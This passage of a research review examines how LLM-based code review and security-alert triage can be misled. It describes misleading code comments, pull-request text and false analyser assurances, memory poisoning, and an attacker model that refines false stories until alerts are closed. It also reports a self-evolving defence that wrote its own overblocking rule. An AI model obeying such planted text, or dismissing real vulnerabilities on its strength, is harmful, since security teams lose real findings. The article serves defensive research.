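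Developers' decisions can mislead even when everyone is honest. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* notes that developers also suppress warnings because the wording is imprecise, the tool is badly configured or the code belongs to a third party. None of these reasons shows that the code is safe, so a system that records each suppression as "not a vulnerability" will learn some wrong answers. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), by Tencent researchers, used a more careful process for its test data. Developers examined each warning, passed unresolved cases to senior reviewers and discarded any that remained uncertain.

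Suppose a company has a function that removes some dangerous characters from user input but misses others. An analyst wrongly dismisses one finding because they think the function makes the input safe. The triage system turns this decision into a general rule and dismisses the next 12 findings that involve the function, three of which are real. If it then counts its own dismissals as further examples, 13 cases will appear to support the rule instead of one.

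How far the mistake spreads would depend on how the system learns. One wrong label will usually have little effect on a model trained on thousands of decisions, so an attacker might need many. But if the system looks up similar past cases, a single wrong entry could affect every finding that matches it.

Guan and colleagues built Memoir, a system of the second kind. It groups past false alarms by the reason they were false and writes a general memory entry for each group. When a new alert arrives, Memoir retrieves up to five relevant entries, and a language model checks whether they apply before giving a verdict. After a confirmed false alarm, Memoir adds the case to the entry, widens the search terms that retrieve it and updates its reliability score. These steps are useful if the original dismissal was right, but if it was wrong, they could spread the error to later alerts.

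The researchers compared a fixed memory with two that kept learning. One of those two checked each proposed update before saving it, and the other saved updates unchecked. The published percentages imply these counts.

| Memory | False alarms removed | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 of 127 | 3 of 6 |
| Updated with checks | 111 of 127 | 3 of 6 |
| Updated without checks | 127 of 127 | 6 of 6 |

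With unchecked updates, the system dismissed every alert in the test. It still got the best F1 of the three, at 0.977, because almost all the alerts were false.

This result comes closest to showing a dismissal spread, but it's weak evidence. The test included only six real vulnerabilities, and nobody planted a wrong dismissal to see what it would affect. It's also unclear whether the figures are real measurements, because the paper calls the comparison an "illustrative scenario" and discusses what it would mean "if the actual results show the same pattern".

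Poisoning a vulnerability triage system by planting a wrong dismissal in it is a plausible attack, but a search of research preprints found no experiment that did this and counted the real findings lost as a result.

Research on other systems makes it more believable that false evidence from other tools could mislead a triage model. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes spam filters that became much less accurate after someone relabelled a small share of the spam in their training data as legitimate. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that a single malicious entry in the notes an AI agent keeps between tasks can influence its later behaviour, and that agents which save and retrieve notes more readily are easier to exploit.

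But some attacks of this kind depend on unrealistic conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that earlier attackers needed direct access to the memory or the agent, or had to get the same text stored hundreds of times. A triage system might be easier to attack in one respect, since an insider who can close findings can already add to its memory legitimately.

An attacker might not need a wrong dismissal to teach a triage system to miss real flaws. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that wrote its own harmful rule after observing a real attack, without anyone tampering with its memory. That rule made the defence block too much, but a similar process could make a triage system dismiss too much. If a contributor repeatedly submitted harmless code that triggered the same false alarm, analysts would correctly dismiss it each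 time, and the system might learn to dismiss a later, similar-looking finding that was real.

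## Which technical defences keep real vulnerabilities in the queue?

Removing attacker-written text is the defence best supported by testing. In the study of code-review tools by Alexopoulos and colleagues, it stopped every attack that had depended on misleading text. Telling a model to distrust the text has given mixed results, and having it check each claim in a separate step clearly helped only one of two models. None of these tests let attackers adapt their attack to the defence, and most didn't count the extra false alarms it might cause.

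### Removing text that an attacker can write

The attack on Claude Code and CodeRabbit worked through text submitted with a code change. Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted the description from each of the 32 changes that the tools had accepted. If the tool still didn't reject the change, they also deleted the code comments and the commit message, a note that developers store with each change.

| | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
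|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted under attack | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped by deleting the description | 12 | 4 |
| Stopped by also deleting the commit message and comments | 4 | 8 |
| Still accepted | 1 | 3 |

Hiding only the description would have stopped half of the attacks. The tools had accepted the four remaining changes even with a neutral description, so misleading text wasn't the cause. Three of them got past CodeRabbit because of a bug in its review process, which the researchers reported to the company. When they simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three in every repeat review.

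At best, removing the text restores the verdict a tool would have reached without it. Removal also deletes honest explanations. The attack experiment included only harmful changes, so it doesn't show how many legitimate changes the tools would reject without a description.

Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before a model reads the code and calls this "trivial but highly effective", but reports no test of it. Its own results suggest a smaller benefit. Since 20 reassuring comments made no difference on average, deleting them would have helped only the occasional model. With 1,000 comments, deleting them would have lowered detection for most models, probably because the repetition revealed the attack.

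Thornton tested four defences on programs with misleading comments and advises against deleting comments. The table shows the share of flaws that each model found. The last column gives the number of flaws that models missed without a defence but caught with it.

| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Perplexity Sonar Pro | Missed flaws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.0% | – |
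| Delete comments | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 17 of 57 |
| Read the code with and without comments | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 20 of 57 |
| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 0 of 57 |
| Add static-analysis findings as hints | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 27 of 57 |

Thornton concludes that deleting comments hurts weaker models by removing helpful context, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek scored 93% with the misleading comments and 89% after they were deleted. It also scored 89% on the programs without comments, which are essentially the same input. Deleting the comments therefore only removed the four points that DeepSeek had gained when it read them, and Thornton's own test found that gain statistically insignificant. Perplexity fell by only one point.

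The table also makes the defences look better than they are. Warnings about suspicious comments recovered none of the missed flaws, yet GPT-5.2's detection rate was five points higher with the warnings, so the two rates can't come from the same tests. The 4,646 defence tests average about 290 for each combination of model and defence, while each undefended rate is based on at most 100. The extra tests probably include the 30 easy programs that distorted other comparisons in the study. The total of 57 missed flaws is also puzzling, because the undefended rates imply fewer than 30.

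Deleting comments still leaves the names of functions and variables, and Thornton cites research in which misleading names made models worse at understanding code. Cloudflare suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones. For very large files, where its models did worst, it suggests prioritising the program's own code over standard library code if the file has to be shortened. It reports no results for either idea.

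### Telling the model to distrust the text

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort, but the model still reads the misleading text. Thornton told five commercial models to treat comments as untrusted and rely only on the code. The number of flaws they found in bare code but missed with misleading comments fell from 14 to 4. With a different instruction, which prescribed a method for tracing data through the program, it fell to 10. These counts are small. Without either instruction, the models also found 13 flaws with misleading comments that they had missed in bare code, so many of the original 14 misses were probably ordinary variation between answers.

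The March 2026 version of the paper by Alexopoulos and colleagues reported much better results. Telling GitHub Copilot to ignore the submitted text and analyse only the code restored every lost detection. In the Claude Code tests, combining an instruction with removal of the text restored 93.75% of lost detections. The later version omits the Copilot tests and tests only removal of the text, so neither figure applies to the attack described above.

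Shahriar and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling models to ignore everything except the code did not stop their attack, even though the attack used fixed text. In the malware study by Choi and colleagues, a similar instruction roughly halved the number of files that Gemini wrongly rated benign.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao tested four ways of presenting an analyser's notes to deepseek-chat. The best one reworded each assurance as a claim that the model still had to verify. When the assurances were false, this raised detection from 64% to 82%, a significant improvement even after correcting for the number of options tested. On 66 new vulnerable functions, however, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily have been chance.

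The researchers had picked the best of four options using the same 83 functions they used to measure its benefit, so luck probably contributed to the measured benefit. False assurances also did less harm on the new functions, so there was less to recover.

Another of the four options deleted the assurances. Detection didn't recover when the assurances were false, and it fell by 10 points when the notes were true. Deleting a false assurance leaves a note with neither the false statement nor the correct warning it replaced, which is close to the comparison missing from the main experiment. Because detection stayed low without the false statement, losing the warning may explain more of the original drop than the false statement itself does.

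### Judging the code before reading the claims

A model could also reach a verdict before it sees any claims. Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat judge each function without notes, then reconsider with them. They told it to change its first verdict only if a note it had confirmed in the code gave a concrete reason. When the notes gave false assurances, detection rose by five points, which they considered a small gain. But only this approach made true notes measurably useful, raising overall accuracy by five points. Both figures come from the functions they used to develop their defences, and their final test didn't include this defence.

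In Thornton's version, the model reads the program once with comments and once without, and the system reports any flaw found in either reading, so misleading comments can't hide a flaw that the model finds in the bare code. The equivalent rule for triage would be to dismiss a finding only if both readings support dismissal.

Both methods need two model calls instead of one. Accepting a flaw reported in either reading also lets in the false alarms from both, and Thornton didn't count those. This could be a serious problem, because most of the models that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested already flagged nearly all fixed files. With such a model, the rule would keep real vulnerabilities in the queue mainly because it would keep almost everything.

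### Checking each claim in a separate step

The most successful defence in *Trusting the Tool* uses two model calls. In the first, the model compares each of the analyser's notes with the code, quotes the line that settles it, and marks the note as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, the model judges the function, with the refuted notes listed separately and labelled as contradicted by the code.

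Liu and Gao chose this method using one set of functions, then finalized their analysis and ran it once on 300 new pairs. The table shows detection when the notes contained false assurances.

| Model | No defence | Separate check | Flaws gained | Flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 54% | 66% | 23 | 6 |
| qwen-plus | 78% | 84% | 15 | 7 |

The gain for deepseek-chat was significant (*p* = 0.002), and its accuracy with true notes didn't change. The gain for qwen-plus and its five-point drop in detection with true notes could both have been due to chance.

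For deepseek-chat, the check raised detection by more than the false assurances had lowered it. On these functions, the false assurances had lowered detection by only about six points compared with true notes. The check probably gained more because a list of refuted assurances identifies the missing protections, and so works as a correct warning. In the development tests, leaving out the refuted notes raised detection by six points, while showing them as refuted raised it by 13.

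Printing the relevant line of code beside each note didn't help, even when the line contradicted the note. The model apparently used the contradiction only when asked to look for one.

The separate check doubles the number of calls, although the first returns only a short answer. It can also reject correct warnings, as deepseek-chat often did, and the second call then lists them as contradicted by the code. This didn't lower overall accuracy in the test, but closing a finding because the check refuted it would be much riskier in a triage system.

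An attacker who writes the code can also target the checks that a triage tool runs on it. CodeRabbit checks some suspected vulnerabilities by searching the code for the function that would make an output safe. In one attack by Alexopoulos and colleagues, a comment contained text that matched the search, so CodeRabbit cleared the finding although the attacker had added no protection to the running code. A model that has to quote the line that justifies its decision could make the same mistake, unless separate software confirms that the line is code and not a comment.

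### Adding an independent analyser

An author's arguments don't affect a static analyser's findings, so those findings can counter misleading text. Thornton ran static analysers first, then included their findings in the model's instructions and asked it to verify each one. This gave the highest overall detection rate of the four defences, 96.9%, and recovered 47% of the missed flaws. It needed only one model call per program, plus the scan.

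The test was unusually favourable to this defence because Thornton had confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in the set. If the hints covered all of them, a team could have caught every flaw by keeping all the tools' findings, and using the models' verdicts only caused some to be missed. The scoring may also have favoured the defence, because a hint names the type of flaw, and an answer that repeated the name while rejecting the finding could have counted as a detection.

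In triage, the model normally starts from a static-analysis finding, so Thornton's defence is close to usual practice. Any extra protection would have to come from a second analyser that works differently from the first, and both could still miss the same flaw. Thornton found that some race conditions (flaws that depend on the timing of two operations), timing leaks and complicated Java permission checks remained hard to detect under every defence.

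Thornton's hints were also all warnings. Liu and Gao advise treating a tool's guarantees as riskier input than its warnings. A team that adds an analyser could therefore pass on its warnings directly but use a separate step to check any claim that the code is safe.

### Why the results disagree

Studies disagree about deleting comments largely because they tested different attacks. Thornton's misleading comments hardly changed detection, so deleting them could recover almost nothing, and any harm from the deletion would stand out. The refined text used by Alexopoulos and colleagues had reversed nearly every correct rejection, so removing it had a large effect. Researchers can only tell whether a defence works by testing it against an attack that succeeds without it.

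The results for instructions are harder to reconcile, because the studies used different models, code, wording and attacks. A direct test would compare the defences using the same models and the same vulnerable and patched functions. Researchers would choose an instruction's wording using one set of functions and measure its effect on another. Results on the patched functions would show whether the instruction improves a model's judgement or just makes it flag more code.

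That test would also need an attacker who can see the defended system's answers and try again. Fixed templates had almost no effect on Claude Code and CodeRabbit, and a team that stopped testing there would have concluded that the tools were safe. Testing a defence only against fixed text can give the same false confidence. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past a defensive instruction, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each rejection would probably do better.

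Removing text that could mislead the model should withstand attacks better than telling the model to distrust it, because an attacker can't refine text that the model never reads. *ALIBI*, a study of code comments, similarly found that isolating code from comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. But an attacker could still mislead the model through names that aren't removed, or write the flaw in a familiar-looking pattern that models tend to overlook.

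The other defences have weaknesses too. If the same model performs both the separate check and the final judgement, text refined to defeat one may also defeat the other. An attacker with a copy of a static analyser can rewrite the flaw until the tool no longer reports it. Combining defences would make the attacker's task harder, but nobody has measured by how much. When Liu and Gao combined the separate check with judging the code first, detection under false assurances rose by only six points, a smaller gain than the check alone produced.

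### Defending against manipulated public scores

None of these defences helps if the misleading input is a public score. An organisation could keep a history of scores, flag sudden changes, or require a second source before it lowers a finding's priority. None of the EPSS studies described earlier, including Ikar's, tested any of these measures against deliberate manipulation.

Keeping a score history takes little effort because FIRST publishes EPSS scores every day. For each open finding, a team would store the score, the date and the model version. If a score changes, the team can check the history to see whether many other scores changed at the same time, as they would after a new model release. A change in only one CVE's score would stand out, but it wouldn't prove manipulation.

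The threshold for an alert is hard to set. The odds of exploitation rose by a factor of about 1.4 in Ikar's demonstration, but by about 49 for CVE-2025-68613, where there was no evidence of manipulation. An alert sensitive enough to catch the first change would probably raise many false alarms, while one with a much higher threshold would mostly flag changes caused by real news.

A more practical alert might go off only when a score crosses the team's cut-off. Someone trying to hide a flaw benefits when its score falls, so the team could keep a finding in the urgent group until a person has checked why its score dropped. Comparing each score with those from a day and a month earlier would make it harder to avoid the alert through many small changes.

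When triage uses a second source, the direction of the rule matters. Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data show what two opposite rules would have done when nobody was known to be manipulating the scores. The EPSS and CVSS lists each contain the top 5% of CVEs by their respective scores.

| Rule for giving a CVE priority | CVEs to fix | Later KEV entries caught |
|---|---|---|
| On the EPSS list | 1,919 | 16 of 40 |
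| On both lists | 268 | 2 of 40 |
| On either list | 3,570 | 19 of 40 |

Prioritising a CVE when either source flags it is harder to manipulate than requiring both to agree, because an attacker has to keep both scores low instead of just one. However, compared with using EPSS alone, this rule nearly doubles the work and catches three more of the 40.

The two sources also have to be independent, but a vendor's vague CVE record could lower both scores. An outsider would find it harder to change facts about the organisation's own systems, such as whether the vulnerable software is reachable from the internet.

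The table lists the evidence for each defence and the main untested conditions. In addition, none of the defences has been tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

| Defence | Evidence | Untested conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all text submitted with a change | Stopped 28 of 32 accepted attacks; the other four didn't depend on the text | Legitimate changes that need an explanation |
| Delete code comments only | Detection rose for two models and fell for two, in an uneven comparison | Comments that an attacker has refined |
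| Instruct the model to distrust the text | Mixed; the best wording in one study failed to replicate | The same instruction across several models and attacks |
| Judge the code first, then read the notes | Five points more detection under false assurances, in development tests | New functions; text written by an attacker |
| Read the code with and without comments | Recovered 20 of 57 missed flaws | False alarms |
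| Check each claim in a separate call | 12 points more detection for one model; six for another, possibly by chance | Code comments aimed at the check; findings from real tools |
| Add static-analysis hints | 96.9% detection; recovered 27 of 57 missed flaws | False alarms; flaws that static analysis can't detect |
| Keep score histories and flag changes | No test | How many manipulated and innocent changes an alert would catch |
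| Require a second source for scores | Workload and catches calculated from ordinary scores | Deliberately manipulated scores |

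## What should a model be allowed to dismiss on its own?

Language models dismiss real bugs even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In one test on Android code, systems that let GPT-5.5 make the decision dismissed 27.5% to 45.0% of the confirmed bugs. Results like this support letting a model raise a finding's priority freely and lower it within limits, but close a finding only if other software can check the reason or a person approves.

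### Mistakes without an attacker

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Android test, which used 200 warnings that static analysers had raised about kernel drivers, the parts of the operating system that control hardware. Forty were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms.

The researchers compared their own system, EVIDENT, with two existing systems that let a model decide whether to dismiss a warning. In EVIDENT, the model prepares an analysis but doesn't make the decision. The existing systems were BugLens, a research system for filtering such warnings, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the whole kernel source. The researchers also ran Codex with an extra instruction to avoid dismissing real bugs and to keep a warning open when unsure. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5.

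| System | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 | Warnings left for people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 58 | 73.0% |
| Codex with the caution instruction | 123 | 11 | 66 | 76.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 59 | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 98 | 71.0% |

With the caution instruction, Codex dismissed seven fewer real bugs and made only one fewer correct dismissal, so the instruction is clearly worth including. But Codex still dismissed more than a quarter of the real bugs.

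EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy in the table, but it's the only system that kept every bug. Accuracy is a poor measure when most warnings are false, because a system that dismissed all 200 would score 80% and miss every bug.

The choice of model made less difference than one might expect. BugLens dismissed 14 real bugs with GPT-5.5, 14 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 17 with GLM-5.1. It dismissed only four with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, but it dismissed just 32 warnings in total with that model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

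Error rates were lower at Tencent, though still substantial. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* compared methods on 433 alarms from the company's advertising software, of which 105 were real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, combines a model with static analysis of the conditions along each path through the code. Depending on the model, it removed 94–98% of the false alarms but also dismissed 12–25% of the real bugs, or roughly 13 to 26 of them. The bugs were null pointers, out-of-bounds accesses and divisions by zero, so not all would be security flaws.

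### Why a dismissal needs more evidence than an alarm

A model can confirm a bug by finding one run of the program that triggers it, but to dismiss a warning, it has to show that no run does. Li and colleagues argue that a plausible explanation can't show this, because it may leave out a run that triggers the bug.

One example is a sound driver that copies user-supplied values into a 16-element array. The driver rejects any count above 16 just before copying, so the code looks safe. However, the count is a signed 64-bit number, and the driver converts it to 32 bits after the check. Some large negative numbers pass the check and become 17 after the conversion, so the driver writes past the end of the array. An earlier model-based filter and a manual review both missed this bug, which the vendor had already patched.

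A static analyser that tracks every possible value would catch it, but running such a precise analysis on the whole kernel is impractical. EVIDENT therefore uses the model to make the problem smaller:

1. The original analyser reports where the untrusted value enters the program, which route it takes and where the error could occur.
2. The model writes a harness, a short C program that sets up just enough of the driver's surroundings to run the suspicious code.
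3. Separate software checks the harness for common mistakes and sends any problems back to the model for repair.
4. Frama-C/Eva, a static analyser, examines the harness and determines whether it can rule out the error.

EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the harness passes its checks and Eva rules out the error. If the analysis times out, or the model can't repair the harness, the warning stays open.

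The main danger is that the harness hides the bug. For the sound driver, a model might reasonably assume the count is between 0 and 16. Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness, even though the real driver has one. EVIDENT therefore requires numeric inputs to cover every value their type allows, and checks that the model's setup code hasn't narrowed them. It also checks that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation and doesn't skip part of the reported route.

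Li and colleagues removed these restrictions to see which ones mattered. When GPT-5.5 chose the input values and nothing checked its harnesses, the system dismissed nine real bugs. Requiring the full range of values reduced the number to one, and also checking the harnesses reduced it to zero.

In another test, letting GPT-5.5 make the final decision from the finished analysis increased both kinds of error. It dismissed four real bugs that Eva had kept open, and it dismissed four fewer false alarms than EVIDENT did. For three of the four bugs, it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers.

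EVIDENT kept all 40 real bugs, but a system that dismissed 7% of real bugs would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The bugs were also similar in origin, since 39 came from the same detector. The researchers developed their checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings used in the test, although a different model wrote those harnesses. They also assumed that the model was trying to do its job, so the test doesn't show what would happen if misleading text in the code persuaded it to write a bad harness.

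The method suits errors that an analyser can define exactly, such as writing past the end of an array. Eva can't determine whether a user should be allowed to see another customer's invoice, because that depends on what the application is meant to do.

EVIDENT takes about 10 minutes and costs about $0.50 per warning. It left 39 more warnings open for people to review than BugLens did, and 14 of those were real bugs, so a team would review fewer than three extra warnings for each additional real bug kept open. That number would rise to about 23 if real bugs were rarer, at one warning in 50 instead of one in five, and the error rates stayed the same.

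Another checkable way to dismiss findings is to improve the rules of the analyser that produces them. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* reports that rewritten rules removed 409 of 500 reviewed false positives and kept seven of eight real findings. The lost finding shows that a rule can be wrong, but anyone can read a rule and test it on known vulnerabilities before using it.

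### Limits on confidence and risk

A team could instead let the model decide but restrict which findings it can close. The most detailed test of this approach used intrusion alerts, which warn that an attack may be under way. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company modelled on public descriptions of Google's systems. Detection software combined signals from the company's logs into alerts, and a model read each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. If the model judged the alert benign with at least 70% confidence, the system closed it.

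One attack can cause several alerts, so Canale counted an attack as erased only when the model had closed all of its alerts. The software had detected 39 of 73 attacks before the model received any alerts.

| Triage | False alarms per day | Detected attacks erased |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with limits | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
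| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31–44% of the detected attacks. No answer cited an event that the model hadn't seen, so invented evidence didn't cause these mistakes. Random variation doesn't appear to have caused them either, since a repeat run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts.

The limits in the third row allowed the model to close an alert only if its reported confidence was at least 90% and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. The detection software calculated this score before the model was involved. The limits recovered six of the 17 erased attacks and let through 4.6 more false alarms a day.

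The limits were also only a partial defence against deliberate deception. Canale had another model play an attacker who could write text in fields such as a program's command line, see the verdict and try again. Fixed instructions to the triage model rarely worked. Plausible false stories, such as that the activity was authorised or routine, worked much better. Flash-lite had already closed 19 of the 46 attack cases without any added text. Within eight attempts, the attacker got it to close 56% of the others without the limits and 30% with them. Against Gemini 4, the attacker had four attempts and succeeded in 17% of cases without the limits and 8% with them.

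The confidence limit is vulnerable to manipulation because the model bases its confidence on the same text as its verdict. A story that leads the model to classify an activity as harmless can also raise its confidence. Stated confidence was unreliable even without an attacker. Flash-lite had a Brier score (the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome) of 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. Some small models that Canale trained for the task reported 90% confidence every time, so the limit had no effect on them.

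The risk limit doesn't depend on the model's opinion, so an attacker can't bypass it by feeding the model a false story. But it only prevents the model from dismissing alerts that already score 0.9 or more. If an attack looks less serious, only the confidence limit can keep the model from dismissing the alert.

### A policy that decides before the model

In Canale's later design, a fixed policy decides which alerts go to the model. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model assesses the rest and still needs 90% confidence to close an alert. The detection stage is also better at linking signals from different systems.

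Canale ran this design on three simulated periods containing 209 attacks. The software detected 127, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

In three new worlds, generated after the design was final, Gemini 4 erased four of the 128 detected attacks. If about 25 of the 128 depended on the model, as before, it erased roughly one in six of those.

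Consulting the policy before the model changed no decisions, because the earlier limits already stopped the model from closing high-risk alerts, but it reduced model calls by 19%. Better detection made a much larger difference. In one world, analysts received alerts for 37% of attacks when Gemini 4 worked with the simpler detection stage and 67% when it worked with the improved one. The number of false alarms was the same.

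Duplicate alerts also helped. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. When the simulated attacker tried to hide seven attacks in this design, it twice got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but another alert for each attack stayed open. Vulnerability triage often lacks this protection, because a flaw may be reported only once, by one scanner, and a single wrong dismissal then removes it from review.

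The policy also doesn't make a poor model safe. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with a small model trained for one pass over the data, the small model erased 15 of the 25 attacks it decided on. The policy limited the damage to 15 of the 127 detected attacks, which is still a lot.

These results may not generalise well. Canale, the paper's only author, designed both the simulation and the systems tested in it. The simulation had about 49 attacks a day among 200 employees, far more than a real company would see, and provided logs and identity records that a real company may lack. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the systems detected a security team's test attacks only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

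The results were also weak on unfamiliar attacks. Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 types of attack. In the first three worlds, the complete system found 113 of 128 attacks of those types, but only 14 of 81 of the other ten types. The detection stage caused this gap, and a triage model can't recover an attack that didn't trigger an alert.

### A graded scheme

Skipping the review of a dismissed finding saves money on average only if the expected loss is less than the cost of the review. Let *p* be the chance that a dismissed finding is real, *L* the loss from dismissing a real one, and *c* the cost of reviewing it. Then *pL* must be less than *c*, so *p* must be below *c*/*L*.

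In the Tencent study, 4–7% of the alarms that the best method dismissed were real. Dismissal without review is therefore worthwhile only if a missed bug does less harm than the effort of about 14 to 25 reviews, or roughly two to four hours of work at ten minutes per review. A crash in a rarely used internal tool might do less harm than that, but a flaw that exposes a customer database would do far more. An attacker can also raise the chance that a dismissal is wrong for the particular finding they want to hide, so an average measured without an attacker is too optimistic.

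This suggests giving a model different authority over different actions. The following scheme is one way to do that, although none of the studies described here tested it as a whole.

| Action | What the model may do alone | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Raise priority | Raise any finding to any level | The team reserves some of its time for findings in their original order |
| Lower priority | Lower a finding by one level, except a critical one | The finding stays open and has a fixed review date |
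| Dismiss | Propose a dismissal | Separate software confirms the evidence, or a person approves |

Raising priority is the safest action because the finding stays open and a mistake mainly wastes time. However, an attacker could trick the model into moving decoys above a real flaw. Reserving some review capacity for findings in their original order limits this risk.

The limit on how far a model can lower a finding's severity has to be measured from the finding's original level. Otherwise, the model could lower it one level at a time until it reached the bottom. The original level should also determine who can dismiss the finding, or the model could downgrade a critical finding to "low" and then dismiss it under looser rules.

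Three invented findings show how the scheme would work, using the levels critical, high, medium and low.

Suppose a static analyser reports a critical SQL injection in a public payment page. The model finds code that converts the input to an integer and recommends dismissal with 97% confidence. The finding stays critical, and a person decides whether to dismiss it. A team might require this even if a second analyser confirms the conversion, since that second analyser could be wrong and one mistake could be very expensive.

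Suppose an analyser reports that an internal image converter might write past the end of an array, and the finding is rated medium severity. The model prepares a harness. If the harness passes its checks and a precise analyser rules out the error, software closes the finding and stores the harness so that anyone can rerun the analysis. If the analysis times out, the model may lower the severity to "low", but the finding stays open and comes up for review in a week.

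Suppose a scanner reports a low-severity CVE in a compression library, and the model classifies the library as used only in the company's tests. Software checks this against the list of components in the released product. If the library isn't listed, the software closes the finding for that release. If it is listed, the finding stays open at "low", and a model-generated argument that the program never calls the vulnerable function can't close it. The finding moves to a higher severity level if CISA adds the CVE to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

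Suppose a false comment misleads the model about all three. The critical finding still reaches a person, and the list of released components doesn't change. The comment might help delay the medium finding by a week, but it can't get that finding closed unless it also leads the model to write a bad harness that passes the checks.

Dismissals should apply only to the version of the code that the evidence covers. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) cites research in which 50.8% of the suppressions developers had added no longer suppressed any warning. A leftover suppression can hide a real vulnerability introduced later.

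### The case for wider autonomy

The best argument for letting models dismiss findings is that people don't have time to check them all. At Tencent, each review takes about ten minutes, and a second reviewer checks every alarm that a developer judges false. Reviewing the study's 433 alarms this way would take about 127 hours. LLM4PFA takes 13 to 58 seconds per alarm, depending on the model, and costs at most 12 cents.

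A team with time to review only 112 of those alarms would find about 27 of the 105 real bugs if it chose alarms at random. With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA kept about 112 alarms, 92 of them real. The team would therefore miss many more real bugs if it refused to use the model because the model dismisses some.

But this benefit comes from the order in which people review the alarms. The team could review the same 112 first, find the same 92 bugs, and leave the other 321 open. Automatically dismissing those 321 would save no additional review time in this example and would make the 13 real bugs among them much harder to find.

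Dismissal is more useful when open findings block other work. Tencent's analyser checks every code change, so developers may have to wait while someone reviews a false alarm. For less serious findings, a team could let the change proceed and leave them open. For more serious findings, the model could replace the first reviewer while a person still checks every proposed dismissal. On the Tencent data, checking 321 dismissals once would take about 54 hours instead of 127.

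Speed also matters less when dismissing reports than when containing attacks. In Canale's simulation, software that automatically isolated affected accounts and devices contained attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when people reviewed every alert. But it contained only 17 attacks rather than the 32 contained with human review, and two of its 16 daily actions affected legitimate activity. Saving 20 minutes can make a big difference during an intrusion, but it usually doesn't when closing a false vulnerability report.

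Models may also become accurate enough to need less supervision. Xiong and Zhang gave coding agents access to the code around each alert. On the OWASP benchmark, the best agent cut the share of harmless test cases flagged as vulnerable from over 92% to 6.3%. On a newer set of C and C++ alerts, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 identified 95.5% of the false alarms with 95.5% precision. If precision here means the share of dismissals that were correct, about one in 22 dismissals was wrong. Xiong and Zhang warn that aggressive filtering can suppress real vulnerabilities.

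A team could reasonably give a model more authority to dismiss one type of low-severity finding after measuring the model's mistakes on the team's own code. The test would need to include attempts to mislead the model and enough real vulnerabilities to reveal a low error rate. Human approval isn't perfect either, as the missed kernel bug shows, and its value depends on how carefully people review.

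### Keeping the permission to close separate

A model that reads code, comments or reports from outsiders shouldn't also have permission to suppress findings, because an attacker who manipulates the model could then get a finding closed without any further check. If the model can only make recommendations, a false one still has to be checked before the finding is closed.

The team can enforce this with two separate accounts. The model's account can read the code and submit a recommendation that contains the finding's number, the proposed action and a reference to the evidence. The second account belongs to a program that can close findings but never reads the code comments or the model's explanation. Before closing one, the program looks up the original severity, confirms that a trusted analyser produced the result, and checks for a person's approval where the policy requires it.

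Telling a model in its prompt not to close critical findings isn't an adequate substitute for removing its account's permission to close them. Codex dismissed 11 real bugs even when it was instructed to be cautious and no attacker was involved. An instruction leaves the decision to the model, while removing the permission prevents it from closing a critical finding even when it makes a mistake.

The restriction has to cover every way of hiding a finding. Many analysers let developers suppress warnings with a comment in the code or a line in a settings file, so a coding agent that can edit either one can hide a finding without closing it. Changing the original severity, the analyser's rules or the labels on past decisions could have the same effect, so the model's account shouldn't be able to change those either.

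*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes AIDA, which triages intrusion alerts and requires stronger evidence to dismiss one than to escalate it. One model proposes a decision, another challenges it in a separate context, and a third judges the dispute or asks for more evidence. This could catch careless reasoning, but a false story in the evidence they share might mislead all three. The judge should therefore have no more permission to close findings than the first model.

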